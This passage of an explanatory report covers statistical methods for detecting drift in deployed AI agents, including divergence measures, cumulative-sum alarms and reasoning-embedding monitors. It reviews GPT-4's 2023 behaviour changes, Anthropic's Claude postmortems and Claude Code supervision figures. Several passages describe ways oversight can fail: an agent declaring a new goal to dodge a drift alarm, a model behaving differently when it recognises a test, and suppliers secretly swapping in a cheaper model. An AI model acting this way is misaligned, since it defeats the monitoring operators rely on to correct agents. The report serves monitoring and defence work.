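The index uses a different calculation for each of its three tool measures. For the choice of tools, it uses the chi-squared statistic, which compares the number of calls to each tool with the number expected from the baseline. Suppose the baseline leads an operator to expect 60 order lookups, 30 emails and 10 refunds in every 100 calls, and a recent window has 50, 30 and 20. The operator squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

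100/60 + 0/30 + 100/10 = 11.7

A value this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The statistic grows with the amount of data, so the same shares in 1,000 calls would give 117. An operator needs to account for the number of calls when using it to judge the size of the change. Rath does not explain how the index converts the statistic to a score between 0 and 1.

The index measures changes in the order of calls with the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. An agent that used to look up an order, check the refund policy, pay and then send an email might begin to pay before checking the policy. The chi-squared statistic would be zero because the agent makes the same calls as before, but the edit distance would be 2. It would also be 2 if the agent swapped two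 harmless lookups, so someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

For parameters, such as the amount of a refund, the index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the baseline share of each category and p is the recent share, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

The result, measured in bits, is zero when the two distributions are identical and rises the more they differ. In the following example, an agent has begun to make larger refunds.

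| Refund | Baseline share q | Recent share p | p × log₂(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| $50 to $100 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Over $100 | 25% | 50% | +0.50 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |

Whether 0.25 bits is a large divergence depends on the number of refunds. With three categories and a well-measured baseline, the probability that chance alone produces a divergence of at least D bits in n refunds is roughly 2^(−nD). For D = 0.25, that is about one in eight for 12 refunds and one in a thousand for 40.

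With more categories, an operator can find the threshold by simulation. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) draw 5,000 simulated windows from the baseline distribution, calculate the divergence of each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the divergences exceed it. They monitor tool calls in windows of 200 and transaction outcomes in windows of 300, with a false alarm rate of 0.5% for each to keep the overall rate at 1%.

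The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the agent does anything that never occurred in the baseline. For example, if the baseline contains no refunds above $500, q is zero for that category, so one such refund gives the same result as a hundred. Operators can prevent this by giving every category a small baseline share. They can also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares p and q with their average and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. For the refunds in the table, it is 0.06 bits.

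### What the simulation of 847 workflows found

In a simulation of 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, Rath reports that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative fall of 42%. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The simulation imitated the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models, so the results depend on its assumptions about how agents degrade. The figures don't measure any company's agents, although Rath describes the data in the limitations section as coming from enterprise applications in financial services.

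The figure of 73 interactions also depends on how drift is measured. The index needs a window of 50 interactions, so it can hardly register drift earlier than that, and a quarter of the onsets came by interaction 52. Drift is counted as starting when the index falls below 0.85, well before the alarm level of 0.75.

The 42% fall is the difference between workflows whose index was below 0.70 and those whose index was above 0.85, not the decline of a typical workflow. Human interventions were about three times as frequent in the drifting group, but part of that gap arises because Rath used the intervention rate as one of the measures to sort the workflows. The small p-values (all below 0.001) add little, because simulating more workflows can shrink a p-value.

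The most effective single remedy tested in the simulation was putting examples from the baseline period into the agent's prompt. After 200 interactions, the index was 0.86 with this remedy and 0.67 with none. The index measures resemblance to the baseline, so a remedy that makes the agent copy its early behaviour should raise the index even if that behaviour was poor.

Marín and Chaudhary have since repeated the figures of 847 workflows, 42% and 73 interactions under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". They mention that the workflows were simulated, but use the figures to support an empirical claim that agents tend to cross a safety constraint within hundreds of operations.

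### A cumulative-sum alarm for the near-limit rate

An operator who tracks a single rate can use a cumulative-sum alarm, which updates a running score after every action instead of waiting for the end of a window. Statisticians developed the method in the 1950s for factory inspection. The operator chooses a normal rate and a raised rate worth detecting. After each action, the alarm divides the action's probability under the raised rate by its probability under the normal rate and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score.

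Suppose the normal near-limit rate is 0.5% and the operator wants to know if it doubles to 1%. The scores are

near-limit action: ln(0.01 / 0.005) = +0.693

any other action: ln(0.99 / 0.995) = −0.005

The total never goes below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. At the normal rate, the small subtractions outweigh the occasional additions and the total stays near zero. At the doubled rate, it rises by about 0.0019 per action on average. If the alarm threshold is 5, the alarm comes about 2,200 actions after the change on average. Dividing 5 by 0.0019 gives a higher figure, roughly 2,600, because it ignores that the floor at zero prevents some of the decreases.

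A lower threshold detects the change sooner but produces more false alarms. These averages assume that near-limit actions occur independently and that the total is at zero when the rate doubles.

| Threshold | Actions from the change to the alarm | Actions between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 2,200 | 114,000 |
| 7 | 3,200 | 850,000 |

For an agent that makes 10,000 refunds a month, a threshold of 5 detects a real change after about a week and gives a false alarm about every eleven months. Lowering the threshold to 3 shortens the detection time by three days but gives a false alarm about every six weeks. Raising it to 7 adds three days but reduces false alarms to about one every seven years.

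The alarm is much less sensitive to changes smaller than the one it was designed for, because the total tends to fall as long as the near-limit rate is below about 0.72%. If the rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, the alarm takes about 25,000 actions on average to go off. A wrong baseline can cause false alarms just as often. If an agent's rate has always been 0.6% but its operator recorded 0.5%, the alarm will go off about every 25,000 actions on average, even though the agent hasn't changed.

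Bursts of refunds can also cause false alarms. Eight near-limit refunds in quick succession add up to 5.5, so a single recall of a $489 phone could set off the alarm in an afternoon. The operator could count all refunds for one recalled product as a single event, but would then be slower to notice an agent that mishandles that product.

### Watching harmless actions as well as prohibited ones

An alarm on near-limit or prohibited actions can respond only once those actions increase. A monitor that tracks all kinds of action might detect a change earlier. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) reports a test of this idea at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank. The paper's measure, M₂, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between observed and expected behaviour, so the refund agent in the earlier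 table would score 0.94.

The researchers simulated 200 episodes of 300 steps, half with drift and half without. At each step, the monitor received 400 decisions in eight categories, one of which was prohibited. Drift began at a step between 60 and 139. For the first 70 steps of drift, the simulation changed only the relative shares of the seven harmless categories. It then moved the prohibited share towards 35%, and the researchers counted a violation when this share passed 10%. A second monitor counted only prohibited actions. The researchers set both monitors to raise false alarms in at most 5% of episodes without drift.

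M₂ warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the count of prohibited actions. This advantage is largely due to the design of the drift, because the count had nothing to detect during the 70 harmless steps. If the harmless phase had lasted ten steps, M₂ could have warned only slightly earlier than the count, and if the prohibited actions had increased first, it might not have warned earlier at all. The paper states that the drift was deliberately constructed in two stages and that the result does not show that M₂ is generally superior.

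"Violation" also has an unusual meaning here. About 1% of baseline decisions, or four at every step, were already in the prohibited category. The experiment therefore measures warning of a large increase in prohibited actions, whereas an operator may want to prevent the first one.

The false alarm rate comes from episodes in which nothing changed. Real agents get new tasks and users, which can change the mix of their harmless actions just as the first phase did, without anything bad following. M₂ would sound the alarm in those cases. It would also miss a harmful change that left every category's share the same, such as an agent refunding the wrong customers at the usual rate. The simulated agents were simple decision rules, not language models. The proposed next test would use working systems, and M₂ would have to beat simpler methods, including cumulative-sum alarms.

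### Comparing the agent's written reasoning

An agent's reasons could also change while its actions stay the same. For example, a lending agent that still approves 73% of applications might have started relying on a detail that applicants can fake. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) tries to detect such changes from the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

The method turns each piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The baseline is the average embedding of approved test runs. The monitor compares this baseline with the average embedding of the latest 100 runs. The distance between the two is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If it exceeds a threshold, a human reviews the agent. If it exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the system takes the agent offline, along with any agents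 that depend on its output. The system uses a graph of these dependencies to choose which other agents to take offline, but not to detect drift.

In a July 2026 simulation with 17 agents, the monitor flagged all seven agents that the researchers had made drift and none of the other ten. The embeddings were artificial numbers rather than output from a language model. The injected drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the test contained no difficult cases. Passing all ten clean agents also involved some luck, since it would happen only about 55% of the time at the false positive rates the researchers chose. They report a single run of the simulation. Even with real text, the method would depend on the agent's written reasoning reflecting how it reaches its decisions, and the researchers cite evidence that it does not always do so.

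The more useful finding concerns the threshold. A natural way to set it is to split the 500 baseline runs into two halves and see how far apart their averages are by chance. For the highest-risk agents, this produced false alarms about 90% of the time, although the intended rate was 5%. The random variation in an average shrinks as the sample grows, and for a comparison of two averages it is proportional to the sum of 1 over each sample size:

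two halves of the baseline: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

baseline against recent runs: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The real comparison is 1.5 times as noisy as the one used to set the threshold, so clean agents regularly exceeded the threshold. For agents with only 50 baseline runs, the threshold was too high. Halves of 25 runs are so noisy that it came out at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one drifting agent got only the milder flag. Narayanan and Nagaraj solved both problems by setting the threshold with random samples of the same sizes as in the real comparison. The same method applies to any feature, including tool counts and refund amounts.

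### A separate baseline for each goal

An agent may behave differently simply because it is doing a different job. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework developed by staff at the British bank Barclays, therefore proposes a separate baseline for each goal. If a refund agent handles both returns and complaints, the monitor compares its handling of complaints only with its handling of earlier complaints. A rise in complaints then does not look like drift unless the agent also handles them differently.

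MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the frequency and order of events. For quantities such as response times, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower. A single extreme value has little effect on this test's result.

Keeping a separate baseline for each goal requires the monitor to know the agent's current goal. If the monitor relied only on the agent's own statement, an agent that had drifted could avoid an alarm by declaring a new goal. MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the declared change. Splitting the data by goal also leaves less for each baseline. If an agent has ten equally common goals, each baseline has a tenth as many actions, and a new goal has none. For a new goal, MI9 uses a similar goal's baseline if possible and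 otherwise starts with cautious thresholds.

The framework detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 test scenarios. This figure covers all six of its mechanisms together, including permission checks and rules about the order of actions, so it does not show how well the drift indicator works on its own. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the monitoring logs and judged the results, and Wang and colleagues say the framework still needs validation in live systems.

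### What detecting injected drift proves

When researchers inject drift, they know exactly when the change began. With ordinary logs, they may not know whether an agent drifted at all, so it is hard to count missed cases or measure how long detection took. A successful test shows that the detector's calculations work and that it can find a change of that size and kind against that level of background noise.

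A test in which the researcher decides how many agents drift cannot show how often agents drift in practice. The tests of M₂ and of written reasoning also don't show how many alarms an operator would get from harmless changes, because their clean runs came from a process that stayed the same. This second gap matters more to an operator, who may stop reading the alarms if most of them come from harmless changes such as new products or busy seasons.

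An operator can test an alarm more realistically by injecting drift into its own logs. For the cumulative-sum alarm, the operator would take several months of real refunds, pick a random starting date, and replace 0.5% of the ordinary refunds after that date with near-limit ones copied from elsewhere in the log. Repeating this from 200 starting dates gives an average detection delay to compare with the predicted 2,200 actions. The operator would also run the alarm on the unaltered log to count false alarms, which will be more frequent than the predicted one per 114,000 actions if near-limit refunds arrive in bursts.

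Operators can also test the alarm against real changes in the logs. Most know when they edited the agent's instructions or added a tool, so they can check whether the alarm would have gone off soon afterwards. (Changes that a model supplier makes without notice need a different method, such as sending the same fixed prompts at regular intervals.) Reviewers would then read a sample of actions from before and after each alarm, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the agent had become worse, better or just different. The operator can judge how often an alarm deserves a response by the share that reviewers attribute to worse behaviour.

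## When the model behind the same name changes

A supplier can replace the language model behind an agent, or alter the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. An operator can check for this by sending the same stored prompts at regular intervals and comparing the replies. Because the prompts stay the same, new customers or products cannot cause a difference in the replies. This is similar to checking a classifier by rescoring a frozen sample of the agent's actions, except that the operator freezes the agent's inputs.

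Suppose the refund shop writes 50 imaginary claims, attaches them to a fixed copy of its order records, and runs the agent 20 times on each. In June, 50 of the 1,000 runs end in a near-limit refund. By September, the live near-limit rate has risen from 1.2% to 1.6%. If a rerun of the test still produces about 50 near-limit refunds, the shop should look first at its customers and prices. If it produces 80, something in the agent has probably changed, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

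The shop can narrow down the cause by also sending prompts straight to the model, without the agent's instructions and tools. A change in those replies suggests that something changed on the supplier's side. If only the complete agent behaves differently, the cause is more likely to be in the instructions, memory or tools.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered the versions separately, so the researchers knew the models had changed and wanted to find out how. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT more often, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks every month and some questions every day.

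These are some of GPT-4's results in the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered and passes its tests (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |
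| Answers an opinion-survey question (1,506 questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Finds the exact answer as a Wikipedia search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime. The June version called 987 of the numbers composite. It was right about 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes. It was prompted to think step by step, but its replies averaged four characters. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

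The paper's first version had tested only primes, which made the fall look much worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) therefore tested 500 composites. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so each did well on only one kind of number. They argued that people who took the study as proof of GPT-4's decline had confused behaviour with capability. A model gains its capabilities in a long and expensive first round of training, while developers regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper further training. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that slightly different prompts could still bring out the ability.

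Chen and colleagues then added the 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still fell. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, because the March version must have classified at least 68% of the composites correctly to score 84% overall. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in this range have one. The March version could identify 16,450 as composite because it is even. So it was doing somewhat more than guessing, but the June score doesn't show that the ability was lost, since the June version hardly ever attempted the steps.

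The June version did worse on the code test because it put formatting marks around its code, which made the file invalid. With the marks removed, it solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version, although a gain of nine could be chance. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original test had penalised formatting that was meant to be helpful. But they also pointed out that such a change can break a product as badly as a lost ability would. An operator whose software runs the code directly would have lost four fifths of its successful runs. The search agent did better with the June version, partly because the March version often found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the agent's software couldn't read.

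Averages can also hide large changes. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8%, yet 27.9% of its answers were different in June. Some answers would have differed without any update, because replies vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues measured this variation for the opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. An operator needs the same kind of rerun before treating a difference as a real change. Even then, it may be unclear whether the model improved. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models had become better or worse.

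### Model Equality Testing

Chen and colleagues set the models to answer with very little randomness, so their tests mostly show each model's most likely reply and can miss changes in how often it gives other replies. For example, an agent that goes from approving a doubtful claim in 30% of runs to approving it in 45% is still most likely to refuse it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole range of replies. The tester collects one batch of replies from a reference model and another from the model under test, using the same prompts and settings. The reference can be a published copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The tester then calculates how similar the replies are within each batch and between the two:

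distance = similarity within batch A + similarity within batch B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each term is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. Suppose the refund agent answers a claim with one word. In June the reply is "approve" 80% of the time and "refuse" 20%, and in September the split is 60% to 40%. Two June replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Two September replies match with probability 0.52, and a June reply matches a September one with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08, and it would be zero if the agent had not changed.

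To compare two longer replies, the study counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Statisticians call this kind of similarity measure a kernel, and the whole procedure a kernel two-sample test. The researchers also tried counting only identical replies, but long replies are almost never identical, so this needed far more data.

Two batches of replies from an unchanged model will differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two new batches, calculate the distance between them, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester flags a change. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

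The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each model, for a batch of 250 replies of up to 50 tokens each. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included watermarking, which biases word choice so that people can later trace the text, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Power was much lower for the mildest form of quantization, from 32 bits to 16.

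The test also had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia passages. An operator may therefore be able to use fixed prompts to detect an update aimed at a different subject, but can't tell from those prompts how the model's behavior on that subject has changed.

### Audits of commercial services

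In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a model as offered by one provider) from nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and failed it only if it differed from both in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. With a false alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one should have failed by chance. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

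Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies were less varied, which could come from a sampling setting instead of altered weights. The test does not distinguish these causes, and failing it doesn't prove that a service is worse. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in coding accuracy. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this role and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

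An operator who runs such a test every week at a 1% false alarm rate should expect a false alarm about once every two years. False alarms may come in runs if the operator reuses one stored reference batch, because an unusual reference batch will look different from every later batch. A larger reference batch reduces this problem, but the operator has to collect it before the supplier retires the old model.

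Later work has tried to make the tests cheaper and more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and reports that these can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. Not every supplier provides these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the replies. It searches for "border inputs", which are prompts whose replies shift sharply when the model changes even slightly. The paper reports that this method performs as well as the probability-based ones and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best test that uses replies alone. A shop whose agent handles refunds could borrow the idea by testing it mainly with claims that it approves about half the time, since a claim that it always refuses will seldom reveal a small change.

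A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning may also raise an alarm when a supplier changes hardware or software in ways that make no practical difference. The operator still needs a second measurement, such as the number of near-limit refunds on the test claims, to decide whether a change matters.

Some tests also allow for a supplier that is trying to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers suppliers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and measures how well tests work when only some replies come from the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits relays, which pass requests to another company's model.

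### Three faults in Claude in 2025

A fault can also accidentally affect some replies and not others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The models kept the same names, and Anthropic attributes the problem entirely to errors in the systems that run them.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models affected |
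|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Word selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

At first the routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests. Anthropic does not give shares for the other two faults.

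The share of affected users can be much larger than the share of affected requests, just as the share of sessions with a denial can be much larger than the share of denied calls. The errors also clustered, because once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. As a result, a few users got a long series of bad replies while most noticed nothing.

The fault in word selection appeared after a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an error that occasionally removed the most likely token. In August, it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This error depended on how many requests the system handled together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and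 fail on the next.

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not stop it from finishing a test task. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. User reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and the early reports looked like ordinary complaints. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had occurred. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

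Model Equality Testing would have had difficulty detecting the early routing fault too. A batch of 250 replies contains about two bad ones when the fault affects 0.8% of replies, and about 40 when it affects 16%. The distance the test measures also grows with the square of the affected share, so a fault in 16% of replies produces less than 3% of the distance it would produce in all of them. An unmistakable symptom is easier to find by searching for it directly. If 0.8% of replies to English prompts contained Thai characters, a tester who looked for them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in about 375 replies.

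Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing the live systems matters because a model can pass every test on a correctly configured server while some customers' requests go to a misconfigured one. Anthropic announced fixes for all the known causes in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

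### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to changes in the product around the model. These changes didn't affect Anthropic's API, so a test that sent prompts straight to Claude would have missed them.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

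Running enough fixed tasks through the complete agent could have detected the lower reasoning setting and the new instruction. Anthropic's evaluations before releasing the instruction showed no loss, but a broader set later included one in which scores fell by 3%. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, an operator would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at a false alarm rate of 5%. A test that starts a new session and finishes in ten minutes never triggers the deletion bug, however often the operator repeats it. Differences between what staff and customers were running also hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers.

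Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and to remove lines one at a time to see what each does. More of its staff will use the public version, and it will gradually roll out any change that might make the agent less capable.

### What a fixed set of prompts misses

Running each of 50 claims 20 times measures the agent's behaviour on those claims precisely, but it can miss problems with other types of claim. Suppose a new model mishandles a type that makes up 0.5% of the shop's work. A random sample of 50 past claims has a 78% chance of containing none of that type. The operator can make such problems more likely to show up by adding rare and risky cases, such as a customer who asks for a large refund in two parts.

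The set also goes out of date, as a frozen sample of actions does. If the shop starts selling furniture, it could keep the old claims so that the series continues, and add a furniture set with its own baseline. An operator should keep its own set private, because a later model may have seen public prompts in training.

Models may recognise that they are being tested. Researchers have measured this by mixing records of tests with records of real use and asking models to tell them apart. Leading models since 2025 have done so clearly better than chance. Developers also count how often a model remarks in its written reasoning that a situation looks like a test, but these counts can miss a model that notices and doesn't mention it. Recognition gives the operator a reason to check whether the model behaves differently when tested, though it doesn't prove that it does.

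If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, a change in how often it recognises tests can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose an agent cuts a $620 claim to $499 in 10% of cases it takes to be real and 2% of cases it takes to be tests. If the old model recognises 20% of the test claims, the operator will see this behaviour in 8.4% of test runs. If a new model recognises 80% of them, the figure falls to 3.6%, even though the agent treats customers the same as before.

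Operators can make the agent less likely to recognise test claims by building them from real ones, changing the personal details, and sending them through the same route as ordinary work. They can also compare the agent's decisions on test claims with its decisions on similar live claims from the same week. If the gap widens after an update, that suggests the test has become a poorer guide to live behaviour.

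## How Claude Code's users and settings changed

A fixed set of test prompts can show whether an agent has changed, but how often it comes close to a policy limit in live use also depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and how closely they supervise it. All three changed for Claude Code within a few months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervised the agent in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic has since published figures on users' tasks and permission settings.

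### How long the agent works before it stops

Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions because Claude Code is its own product. It also analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service other companies use to build agents on Claude. For privacy reasons, a Claude model classified the data, and staff could not inspect it.

Anthropic used the length of a turn as a rough measure of autonomy. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the roughly three months to early January 2026.

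The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks. Turn length can mislead, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn and a model that asks fewer questions has longer turns, even if users behave as before.

After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the distribution of turn lengths. It also suggests that people moved from hobby projects over the holidays to narrower tasks at work.

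New users alone could substantially lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Suppose 0.1% of turns last more than 45 minutes, and the number of turns then doubles because of new users who never let the agent run that long. Only 0.05% of turns now exceed 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls, even though the original users work exactly as before.

### Approvals and interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full auto-approval, so that it never asked for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

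Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

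The increase in auto-approval may partly reflect which users reached 750 sessions. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in that time required averaging at least about five a day, so the later figure describes only very heavy users. For example, if one new user in five is a heavy user who auto-approves 40% of sessions from the first day, and the others auto-approve 15%, the average for new users is 20%. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average there is 40%, even though no one has changed how often they auto-approve. Comparing heavy users' early sessions with their later ones would show how much of the rise is due to growing trust.

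### A different mix of tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

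If operating software brings the agent closer to a policy limit than fixing code does, this shift alone would raise its near-limit rate, just as a larger share of furniture refunds raised the combined rate of the clothing and furniture agents. The mix of users can also affect this rate, because a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, while one from an expert led to about 12. If novices and experts send equal numbers of prompts, experts account for 71% of the actions, so a near-limit rate per action would mostly describe their sessions.

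### Permission settings in mid-2026

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python or Node, which can run almost any code. These appear to be shares of all command-line users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, so a three-month-old baseline would be about 13 points out of date.

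Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The share of actions that ran without review could be different. For example, if those sessions averaged four times as many actions as the others, they would account for 57% of all actions. The 25% also can't be compared directly with the 20% and 40% in the February study, which counted sessions with full auto-approval however the user had set it up.

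A user's allow rules change which actions they review. Suppose a user approves 93 of 100 prompts, then writes a rule that covers 50 of the approved commands. They now approve 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, although their judgement is the same. Such rules would therefore tend to lower the approval rate. The rate rose between Anthropic's March and August accounts, so something else must have outweighed their effect. For example, the users who refused most often may have moved to other modes.

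On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, so the classifier now reviews many commands that used to run unchecked.

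This can lower the denial rate while increasing the number of denials. Suppose a team's agents run 10,000 shell commands a month, of which 6,000 are Python commands covered by an allow rule. People review the other 4,000 and refuse 40, or 1%. After the switch, the classifier reviews all 10,000. If it denies the same 40 plus 12 of the Python commands, denials rise to 52 but the denial rate falls to 0.52%. An operator who looked only at the rate might think the agents had improved or the reviewer had become more lenient.

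### When the total rises but both groups improve

Changes in supervision can similarly affect the near-limit rate. In the following example, an operator's agents take 100,000 actions a month. Some agents are supervised, meaning a person approves each action, and the rest are autonomous.

| Month and group | Share of actions | Near-limit rate | Near-limit actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, supervised | 90% | 0.20% | 180 |
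| First month, autonomous | 10% | 1.00% | 100 |
| First month, all | 100% | 0.28% | 280 |
| Second month, supervised | 50% | 0.15% | 75 |
| Second month, autonomous | 50% | 0.80% | 400 |
| Second month, all | 100% | 0.475% | 475 |

The overall rate rises by 70% even though it falls in both groups, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It rises because autonomous agents, which have a much higher rate, now do half the work instead of a tenth.

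Standardisation removes the effect of the changing mix by applying the same shares to both months. With the first month's shares, the second month's rate is

0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 0.80% = 0.215%

This is 23% below the first month's 0.28%. The operator could also use the second month's shares for both months, which gives a fall from 0.60% to 0.475%, or 21%.

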